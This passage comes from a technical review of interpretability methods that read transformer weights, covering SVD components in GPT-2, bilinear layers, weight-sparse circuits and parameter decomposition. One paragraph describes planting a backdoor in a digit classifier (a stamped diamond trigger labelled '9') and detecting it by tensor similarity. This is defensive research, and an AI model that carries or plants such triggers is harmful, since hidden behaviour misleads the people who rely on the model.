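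Exact match is a poor measure for the years task, so the score of 0.33 doesn't necessarily mean the masked model failed. If the original model's top answer is "28" and the masked model's is "30", the two don't match even though both are right. The total probability of all later years would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't report it.

The masks show that a small share of the singular directions is enough for a narrow task. They are weaker evidence that singular directions are the right parts to look for. Completing sentences about John and Mary requires only a small part of what a language model can do, so masks over another set of perpendicular directions might remove just as much. Randomly rotating the 64 directions within each head and retraining the masks would test this, but Ahmad and colleagues did not include such a comparison.

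### Several directions in one head

Earlier work had labelled head 9.6 (head 6 of block 9, counting from zero) a mover head, which copies names to the output. Ahmad and colleagues found that three of its QK directions kept by the John and Mary masks respond to different things.

The strongest direction, $S_1$, has a mask of 0.53 and responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other, whatever the task. Direction $S_7$, with a mask of 0.64, separates names from actions. Names contribute an average of +3.5 to the attention score along this direction, and verbs such as "went" and "gave" contribute −4.4. Direction $S_{28}$ has a mask of 0.97, and Ahmad and colleagues interpret it as a signal that marks people. Its value is 5.2 for the first "Kevin" in a sentence and 0.5 for "the".

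The label for $S_{28}$ fits only loosely. The second "Kevin" scores 2.1, while "and" scores between 2.9 and 3.9. In these prompts "and" directly follows the first name, so part of the pattern may reflect position. Another label, in head 10.0, has less support. The paper describes one direction there as favouring the correct name because it gives that name the higher score in 54–59% of cases, but choosing between the two names at random would be right 50% of the time.

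For the pronoun task, Ahmad and colleagues used masks and also changed the directions' activity. They took OV directions whose token lists contained words such as "he" or "herself", and replaced each one's activity with its average on prompts about the opposite gender. They report that this flips the model's pronouns with perfect accuracy, but it does so only when the change is amplified. At natural strength, the swap turned 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions into "he". Doubling the change raised these to 100% and 67%, and both reached 100% at five times the natural strength.

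The amplified results are weak evidence of how the model works. The experiment adds the change to the residual stream just before the unembedding, so adding a direction whose token list favours "she" must raise the score of "she", and adding enough of it will push that score above the score of "he". The result at natural strength is more informative. On masculine prompts, the lead of "he" over "she" fell from +2.5 to −1.1, so the variation in these few directions is large enough to decide the answer. On feminine prompts, the change removed only 1.8 of the 2.8 lead of "she" over "he", so other parts of the model must also contribute.

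Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They treat each matrix separately, so they may miss behaviour that depends on several at once. Their masks can select only from the singular directions, although a mechanism might lie between two of them. They tested one small model, and they do not claim to have established the causal role of each direction.

### Changing the signal between two heads

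Merullo and colleagues used the weights to pick out one component in each of GPT-2's inhibition heads that composes unusually strongly with mover head 9.9. They predicted that if these components carry the information about which name to avoid, changing them would change where the mover head attends.

They measured this with an *inhibition score*, the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. The intact model's score averages about 0.7. Setting the predicted component's singular value to zero in one head at a time typically lowered the score by 7–14%, though it made little difference in head 7.3.

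They next replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of the direction its component writes. This bypasses the head's attention, so the new output carries no information about the actual names. Multiples of one sign made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples of the opposite sign made it avoid the second. The signal therefore encodes position and would be the same for any pair of names. Neither random heads nor other components had this effect.

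Interventions like this can mislead, because a push along some direction can change behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. To check, Merullo and colleagues swapped the components' activity between prompts that differ only slightly. The swap removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead in the output scores and reversed the prediction in 35% of cases. These figures are compatible because removing the whole lead would, on average, leave the two names tied. With a direction that other researchers had optimised for this task, the figures were 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions taken from the weights came close to this, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

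The same components matter outside the task that identified them. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that list several objects, then list all but one of them again, so that the model has to supply the missing one. They set three of the inhibition components to every combination of values on a grid and recorded which objects the mover head attended to. In different regions of the grid, the head attended to different positions in the list. With around nine or ten objects, these regions became small and fragmented, which may partly explain why the model does badly on long lists.

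Setting the components to the region for the correct position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, which the unmodified model achieves with four. The experimenter has to know where the answer is to make this change, so it can't be used to repair the model. Even with this help, the model failed on about half of the eight-object lists, which supports the idea that the signal has too little capacity for longer lists.

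Analysis of the weights also found a strong connection that this task does not use. Among the heads not previously linked to the mover head, head 8.3 had the strongest connection, through its largest component. Deleting that component lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, the head often attends to words that could plausibly come next. In short sentences written to test this, it attended much more strongly to nouns that suited the current verb, as "pork" suits "eating" but not "drinking". Using the component to influence the mover head gave inconsistent results across examples. The connection may well be real, but Merullo and colleagues could not establish what it does.

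### Large singular values and small effects

Merullo and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a single component to keep in each inhibition head, removing the other 63. Keeping the component that composed best with the mover head preserved an inhibition score of 0.3 out of 0.7, compared with 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value.

Ahmad and colleagues likewise say that their learned selections reproduce the model much better than the same number of directions chosen by singular value or at random. They cite an appendix for the figures, but it doesn't contain them. Their pronoun data gives firmer support. The table below shows how much each of four OV directions writes, calculated as its singular value times its average activity.

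| Direction | Top tokens | Singular value | Written, "he" prompts | Written, "she" prompts | Difference | Mask |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head 11.7, first | herself, her | 22.07 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| Head 10.9, first | her, she | 9.15 | −2.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| Head 9.7, second | his, he | 8.87 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Head 6.3, thirty-first | they, them | 4.64 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

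The direction in head 11.7 has by far the largest singular value and a clearly feminine word list, but the masks discard it. Its activity is almost the same on both kinds of prompt, so it cannot determine which pronoun the model predicts. Someone with only the weights would probably have picked it as the model's main direction for "she".

The model may still need this direction even though its mask is zero. The mask replaces the direction's activity with its activity on a corrupted prompt, which is nearly identical, so the replacement has almost no effect. Deleting the direction would remove a vector about 17 units long that pushes towards feminine words on every prompt, and other directions may be set to balance that push. Ahmad and colleagues avoid mixing in corrupted activity for QK matrices partly because training pushes a useful direction's mask to zero when the corrupted value happens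 to be close to the true one. Their OV masks have the same problem.

The direction in head 6.3 is harder to explain, because its mask is 1.00 even though its activity differs just as little between the two kinds of prompt. It comes five blocks before the direction in head 11.7, so later layers may amplify what it writes.

Other evidence suggests that components with larger singular values should matter more. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a toy model in which they could see every feature directly. It stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its single attention head had to attend whenever one token contained a particular feature and another token contained a second. After training, the head had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger version,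 the head had to respond to 20 pairs of features of decreasing importance. It learned one component for each pair, and the more important pairs had larger singular values.

The toy model also suggests how perpendicular singular vectors can match features in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. The features that the head used became nearly perpendicular to the others during training, while the rest shared the remaining space. Franco and colleagues studied heads with at least as many dimensions as feature pairs to detect, so their result does not cover heads that detect more pairs than they have dimensions.

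These findings may be consistent with the ones from GPT-2. In the toy model, every feature occurs equally often, and "importance" refers to everything the head is trained to do. Sentences about John and Mary are a tiny part of GPT-2's training text, and the strongest QK direction of head 9.6 responds to the first token of any text, which has little to do with names. Singular values may therefore partly reflect how much a component matters over all text, but be a poor guide to how much it matters for a particular task. That would fit Staats and colleagues' finding that deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage to predictions on general text. Size is of some use even for the John and Mary task, since the best-composing components in three of the inhibition heads had the second, third and seventh largest singular values out of 64.

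### Scoring components by their contribution to a word

An analyst can also calculate, without training masks, how much each component adds to the score of the word the model predicts. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak do this for MLP layers with *subspace contribution analysis*. It measures the direct contribution of each *detector-effector unit*, a linked pair of reading and writing directions. According to Yan and colleagues, a small set of the top-ranked units is enough to recover the predicted word.

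This kind of test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the ranking favours units that raise the word's score and leaves out those that lower it. Suppose three units add 3, 2 and −4 to the score of "Paris", for a total of 1. Keeping the top two gives 5, so the reduced model predicts "Paris" more confidently than the full model, and the explanation omits the unit with the largest effect. Comparing the two models' probabilities would reveal this, as would an ablation run. A unit's direct contribution also excludes its effects through later layers.

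Xue and Andrzejak's speed claim rests on a comparison with baselines that include cross-layer transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which learn many feature directions from activations. The claim is plausible because an SVD takes seconds and needs no training, but speed is not evidence of which method finds the right parts.

Yan and colleagues object that a circuit made of a few singular components is not small, because each component reads from and writes to almost every coordinate. In the smallest GPT-2, a single component of an MLP matrix involves 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 connections. Their method splits a matrix into two factors that are mostly zeros, so that each component involves few coordinates. The objection is stronger for the 3,072 neurons, which the nonlinearity treats one at a time, than for the 768 entries of the residual stream, where rotating the axes would change the number of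 connections without changing the model.

### Cutting a matrix into blocks first

Manvi and Tajreen factor a matrix in blocks of columns, a method they call *tiled SVD*. Their comparison with ordinary SVD is biased against whole-matrix directions because those directions are perpendicular. This affects their attention results as well as the MLP results discussed earlier. For the attention output matrix in Gemma-2-2B's layer at index 12, the average direction accounts for 20.2% of the output with tiled SVD and 9.0% with ordinary SVD. With the default settings, each average covers eight directions, so the eight from ordinary SVD together account for about 72% of the output.

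Another weakness of the blocks is that, in MLP layers, they depend on the arbitrary order of the neurons. Each column of the output matrix belongs to one neuron, so reordering the neurons, with matching changes to the other matrices, would put different neurons in each block and produce different components without changing the model's behaviour. Blocks make more sense for attention, where neighbouring columns belong to the same head.

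The most useful result in the preprint concerns the matrices that failed. Gemma's MLP neurons are gated: the layer computes $g(x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x$, which multiplies each neuron's value by its gate. Directions from the raw "up" weights did not pass Manvi and Tajreen's tests. They passed after each row was multiplied by its neuron's average gate value:

$$W^* = \mathrm{diag}(\bar g)\, W_{\text{up}} .$$

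The averages $\bar g$ come from running the model on Wikipedia text, so these components no longer depend on the weights alone. Averaging can also hide an important neuron that is rarely active. If its gate is 5 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is 0.05, and the neuron contributes little to $W^*$. The raw attention value matrices also failed, and the default fix for them is to fit a new linear map to recorded activations, which is even further from reading weights.

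Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices passed, and describe their tests as fixed in advance. But their program tries several block sizes and several versions of the difficult matrices, then keeps the best attempt that passes. The thresholds are also low, requiring block directions to beat random ones by only 0.005, or 0.002 for the adjusted matrices. Another test measures how well a few block directions reconstruct the output, but compares them only with random directions, not with an ordinary SVD. The study covers a single model, and both researchers work for Aquin Labs, the company whose method it evaluates. Its failures are therefore more informative than its passes, because even with this much freedom, the "up" and value matrices did not pass in their raw form.

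### When other components make up the difference

Removing a component can have little effect even though the model uses it. Suppose two components each raise the right token's attention score by 4 relative to the only other token. With both, the right token gets 99.97% of the attention. Removing either one lowers this only to 98.2%, so each looks almost irrelevant, but removing both lowers it to 50%.

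Later components can also compensate for the removal of an earlier one, as GPT-2's backup heads do for its mover heads. If a mover head adds 3 to the score of "Mary" and its removal causes a backup head to add 2.5, the measured effect is only 0.5. To measure the full 3, an analyst can record the later layers' outputs on a normal run and keep them fixed at those values while removing the mover head. Millidge and Black suspected similar redundancy when deleting single directions rarely changed GPT-2's overall behaviour. Redundancy might also explain why deleting the component in head 7.3 made so little difference, though Merullo and colleagues don't make that claim.

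Removing components in groups would reveal this kind of redundancy, but the smallest GPT-2 has about 685 million pairs of singular directions, too many to search. Learned masks avoid the search because training adjusts the mask values for all the directions at once. However, training penalizes every direction kept, so when several do the same job, it tends to remove those that aren't needed. This seems to happen in the task about years. In head 9.1, six QK directions usually give their highest score to the last two digits of the starting year. Five of them have a mask of 1.00. The sixth has a mask of 0.00003, although it scores those digits highest in 91% of prompts, more often than three of the others. Its average score for them is the lowest of the six. A mask near zero may therefore only mean that the other directions were enough, though a mask near one is reasonable evidence that the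 model uses a direction.

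## Networks designed so that their weights can be read

Nonlinearities and overlapping features make the weights of an ordinary network hard to read. Researchers can build a network without one of these obstacles and see whether that helps. Some have removed the elementwise nonlinearity from the MLP layer, and others have forced nearly all the weights to be zero.

### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

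A *bilinear* layer is a gated MLP layer that leaves out the nonlinear function and keeps the multiplication:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Another matrix, $P$, then writes the result to the layer's output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how to read such a layer from its weights.

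Choose an output direction $u$, and let $c_a$ be the amount that neuron $a$ writes along it, which is an entry of $P^\top u$. If the neuron reads $w_a$ and $v_a$, the layer's total output along $u$ is

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top B\, x, \qquad B = \tfrac12 \sum_a c_a \big(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top\big).$$

Averaging each term with its transpose makes $B$ symmetric and changes nothing, because $x^\top M x$ and $x^\top M^\top x$ are the same number. $B$ contains only weights, and its entries give the strength of the interaction between each pair of inputs. Since a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$,

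$$x^\top B\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i^\top x)^2 .$$

Each eigenvector contributes the square of the input's projection onto it, multiplied by its eigenvalue, whose sign determines whether the contribution raises or lowers the output. These contributions sum exactly to the output for every input.

The simplest example is a single neuron that multiplies its two inputs:

$$x_1 x_2 = x^\top \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} x .$$

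The eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$, along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $-\tfrac12$, along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, so

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2}{4} .$$

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two components contribute $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, they contribute 1 and 0. The neuron therefore computes logical AND. It still computes AND if the inputs are 0 or 10, but with a larger output, whereas the ReLU neuron in the earlier AND example computed something close to a sum for those inputs.

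No fixed matrix can do the same for ReLU. Doubling $x$ multiplies $x^\top B x$ by four, and negating $x$ leaves it unchanged, but ReLU has neither property. Appending a constant 1 to the input, which lets a bilinear layer represent linear terms and offsets, doesn't help, because a polynomial that is zero for every negative number is zero everywhere. A matrix that reproduces a ReLU layer has to change with the input. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, a method that writes an entire ordinary transformer as one array of numbers that is different for each input.

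### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They used the output for each class as $u$. Only a few of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and their eigenvectors looked like strokes. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom curve. Keeping a handful of eigenvectors per digit reportedly lowered accuracy by 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of networks of the same size trained from different random weights had cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

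These clean strokes came from adding noise to the training images as well as removing the nonlinearity. Without the noise, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge. Moderate noise made them look like digits and raised accuracy from 97.6% to 98.1%. Because the stray pixels were visible in the weights, an analyst could detect the overfitting without a test set.

The strongest positive eigenvectors also don't always explain a decision. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network still classified it as a 5, because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 6 and 8 more than 5.

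In a test with a known answer, the network had to detect images that resembled either one particular "1" or its photographic negative. The weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target image. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to find the rule in a conventional network. But the rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well, since the square of a single dot product is large both for an image and for its negative, so a rule without this form would be a harder test.

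Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct adversarial masks, patterns that make the network misread an image when added to it. Adding an eigenvector itself would also activate similar eigenvectors for other digits. They therefore solved for a mask $m_i$ with

$$q_j^\top m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & j = i \\ 0 & j \ne i \end{cases}$$

across the ten strongest positive eigenvectors in the chosen set. The masks lowered accuracy much more than randomly shuffled copies did, and pushed the network towards the intended digit. Constructing them took no training and no runs of the network. For a network trained without noise, a mask confined to the edges of the image also worked, although choosing those edge pixels required knowing which ones the dataset rarely uses.

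### Negation in a language model

In a deeper model, an MLP layer's output goes to other layers, so the analyst needs some other source of meaningful output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which learn from recorded activations, so data enter the analysis at this step. (They also describe an SVD of all the interaction matrices together, which needs no such directions. On digits, its strongest output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from 5.)

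Their main language example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. One output feature in the fourth layer is active on words such as "not" and "never" when the model should predict a positive word such as "good". The interaction matrix shows that this feature needs both a negation and a negative sentiment in the input, since neither has much effect alone. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are close to the equal and opposite pair in the $x_1x_2$ example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions cancel, while adding a negation favours the positive one.

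The two eigenvectors' combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, and 0.76 when the feature was active. They therefore capture the main idea of the computation but miss much of the variation in the activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. They also tested many other features in three models, and for most of those features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active.

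However, these correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the language model's weights stayed the same. The autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A layer can therefore look hard to read because the analyst chose poor output directions, and the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality would barely show the problem.

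At least in small models, the bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, the gated layer now common in language models. After the same number of passes through the stories, a bilinear transformer had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for one with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data. With equal training time, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for the SwiGLU model.

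### Stacking bilinear layers

Two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree 4, and $L$ layers can reach degree $2^L$, so a single matrix no longer describes the result. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to such stacks. Their algorithm, which uses no data, makes each layer's weights orthonormal in turn and moves whatever remains into the next layer. It then ranks the hidden directions between layers by how much of the whole network's weight array passes through them, and removes the lowest-ranked ones.

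They tried it on a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs. The network lost no accuracy when they removed about 70% of its hidden dimensions, and only a little when they removed 90%. They also measured the effective number of dimensions at four points in the network. A separate SVD at each point gave between 83 and 229, while the new algorithm gave between 2 and 13. The SVD figures are higher because an SVD of one matrix ranks a direction highly if the matrix writes to it strongly, even if later layers don't use it. An SVD of a single matrix in an ordinary network has the same weakness.

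In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction strength involved the constant input, which makes those layers almost linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. This may not work in a deeper network that uses its early layers for more complicated interactions. The bilinear networks were also slightly less accurate than ordinary networks, although the paper's abstract claims equal accuracy. With one to four layers, the bilinear networks scored 83.8% to 86.5%, while ReLU networks scored 85.7% to 88.0%.

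Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, also replaced softmax attention with the product of two linear attention patterns. The resulting transformer computes a polynomial, and its weights can be compared with another model's even when the two arrange the same computation differently. For example, two single-neuron layers both compute $x_1x_2$ if one has $W = (1,0)$ and $V = (0,1)$ and the other has the two swapped. The cosine similarity between their weights, compared entry by entry, is zero. Their *tensor similarity*, the paper's new measure, is 1 because it compares symmetrised weights. Tensor similarity equals 1 exactly when one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's for every input.

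The measure is the cosine similarity between the two models' outputs over normally distributed inputs, and it can be calculated exactly from the weights alone. For ReLU networks, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues could only estimate averages of this kind. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that ordinary networks do not appear to allow a measure that is at once independent of data, unaffected by rearranging the weights, and feasible to compute.

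The researchers tested tensor similarity on a backdoor. During training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the house-number images and labelled those images "9". Comparing the outputs of earlier and later versions of the model on clean images did not reveal the change. Tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. But the method requires an earlier version of the model, which an outside auditor may not have. A change in similarity also doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

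### Training with most weights at zero

An ordinary MLP neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, which makes its weights hard to follow even where they involve no nonlinearity. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes transformers trained on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of each layer's activations to be nonzero.

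This gives the residual stream meaningful axes, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, which the training method rules out. A single entry of the residual stream vector, such as the 300th, may therefore have a meaning of its own.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned masks that removed as many *nodes* (neurons, attention channels, and reads or writes of single residual entries) as possible while keeping the loss on the task below a target. They removed a node by fixing it at its average value. The remaining circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed tests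 of both sufficiency and necessity.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer writes two signals, one that marks any opening quote and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

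The team used task data to find this circuit, but they also asked whether someone could have found it by inspecting connections. They are optimistic because its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. For a circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283 such connections, plus another 1,217 through components the team left out of the simplified description. They think this second circuit would be hard to trace without task data.

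The bracket circuit gives the best evidence that such explanations are right. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is correct, a stray bracket in an earlier comment should make the model classify a flat list as nested, and a very long list should dilute the average so much that the model classifies a nested list as flat. Both predictions were correct, and the second held in the complete model as well as the reduced circuit. Few singular-vector studies predicted a mistake that nobody had yet observed.

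Making the weights sparser in a model of fixed size produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, because current chips are designed to multiply blocks of nonzero numbers. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable ones.

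### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit with a low loss may still misrepresent the model it came from. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, which also looked easy to understand. Drori then used the pruning procedure to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she". The pruning evidently assembled a mechanism that the original model had no reason to contain.

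Some nodes also changed their meaning. In one circuit, a node responded negatively to female names, while in the full model it responded positively to male ones. In another, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it attended mainly to the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, in which the pronoun had to match the gender of the first. Drori pruned using only sentences whose names had different genders. A circuit that picked the opposite of the second name's gender would get all of these right but fail when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, compared with 81% for the full model.

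Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. The results therefore show that searching for the smallest circuit can lead to a misleading one, not that the OpenAI circuits are wrong. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their circuits do not meet stricter standards of faithfulness. Testing predictions on the complete model, as they did with brackets, avoids much of the problem.

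### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning for a task shows what a weight does on that task, but the weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to describe when each weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

Researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, read those passages and wrote 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight matters. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

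To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true and measured the model's loss, $L_f$. With $L_0$ for the normal loss and $L_\varnothing$ for the loss without the weight,

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0} .$$

The *inverse* is the recovery when the weight is present only where $f$ is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where $f$ is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where $f$ is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions.

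The inverse is meant to exclude overly broad descriptions, but it adds little information beyond the recovery. In the paper's printed examples, the two add up to almost exactly 1, so a function that passes one check nearly always passes the other. Only the limit of half the positions excludes broad functions. If a weight matters at 5% of positions, a function that is true at those and many others could still pass.

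The researchers chose each function on one sample of text and tested it on others. The strictest test used ten new samples and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
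| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero MLP weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The share of interpretable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample. The later paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.

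Part of the gap may come from measurement, because a single weight in a dense model usually changes the loss so little that noise can hide any pattern. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models did better at every effect size, but their sample from Pythia contained no weights with large effects. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

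The paper also claims that the great majority of all parameters in the sparse models have an explanation. This total includes the zeros, which make up 98–99% of the weights, so the claim would hold even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect speech verbs such as "whispered". Of the 20 input weights with the strongest effects, six respond to speech verbs, but three others inhibit the neuron on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. A label based on the neuron's activations would hide these separate influences. Another weight, which helps the OpenAI model avoid closing a string too early, scored −0.98 when the functions were given only the current token and 0.83 when they were also given the previous eight. Some of the weights that failed may likewise need a richer description than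 these functions allow.

Every explanation and score comes from running the model, so none of this is static analysis. The explanations also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### From designed networks to ordinary ones

Pearce and colleagues tried converting an existing model to bilinear layers. SwiGLU's nonlinear function has a parameter $\beta$ that controls how sharply it bends. At $\beta = 0$ the function is a straight line, which makes the layer bilinear. They lowered $\beta$ to zero while fine-tuning TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens. The loss ended at 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy fine-tuned the same way with its nonlinearity kept. The small difference suggests that a model can be converted without losing much performance. But they measured only the loss, so it is unknown whether the converted weights are readable. Even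 if those weights are readable, they describe the converted model, which may compute some things differently from the original. The converted model also still has its softmax and normalisation.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary dense model without changing the dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated that change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model treat "return True" like "while True", had a weaker effect.

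These edits show that a signal found in the sparse model can steer the dense one, but the dense model's weights may compute that signal differently, because the bridges match activations and could connect two different mechanisms. Gao and colleagues also found that errors on individual tokens have a correlation of 0.93 between sparse and dense models, compared with 0.94 between two dense models. That is weak evidence of shared circuits, since some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

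They suggest two ways to use sparse models despite their cost. One is to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for circuit patterns that larger dense models might share. The other is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, so that it only needs to cover a small part of what the dense model does.

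## Components found with the help of data

Researchers train sparse and bilinear networks to be easier to read. Parameter decomposition instead starts with an ordinary trained network and learns how to split its weights into parts. It is the main alternative to SVD for choosing the right parts.

The reason to learn components from data is that a matrix has many exact splits, as the two-by-two example at the start showed, and a network need not organise its computation along the perpendicular directions that SVD picks. Cao and colleagues use activations to narrow down these splits, because activations show what information is present when the model uses a component and what the component produces from it.

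All the methods in this section run the model on data, usually for thousands of training steps, so none of them is static analysis, even though they return pieces of weight matrices.

### Three requirements for a component

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* in January 2025. Each component, $P_c$, has an entry for every weight in the network, so one component can cover a mechanism that spans several layers. In the paper's example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across neurons in several layers, but the fact could still be a single direction in the space of all weights. Removing that direction should then have no effect on inputs unrelated to the sky.

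Training turns the three requirements (the components sum to the weights, few are needed on any input, and each is simple) into three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal L_{\text{faithful}} &= \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta,\ \sum_c P_c\Big), \\
\mathcal L_{\text{minimal}} &= D\Big(f(x;\theta),\ f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c\in \text{top }k} P_c\big)\Big), \\
\mathcal L_{\text{simple}} &= \sum_{c\in\text{top }k}\ \sum_{l,m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p} .
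\end{aligned}$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$. The exponent $p$ is below 1, which favours low rank. With $p = \tfrac12$, one singular value of 4 adds 2 to the penalty, while four singular values of 1 add 4 in total.

To choose the top $k$ components for an input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each one. It then runs the network with only those components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

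In this design, a hundred components take up a hundred times as much memory as the network itself. The results are also very sensitive to $k$, which researchers have to choose without knowing how many mechanisms a typical input uses. Gradients can also be a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed entirely.

### Removing components by random amounts

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from June 2025, replaces the network-sized components with rank-one components, $u_c v_c^\top$, each belonging to a single matrix. A matrix can have more components than its rank. A mechanism that needs several ranks or layers is therefore split into several components, which researchers have to group afterwards.

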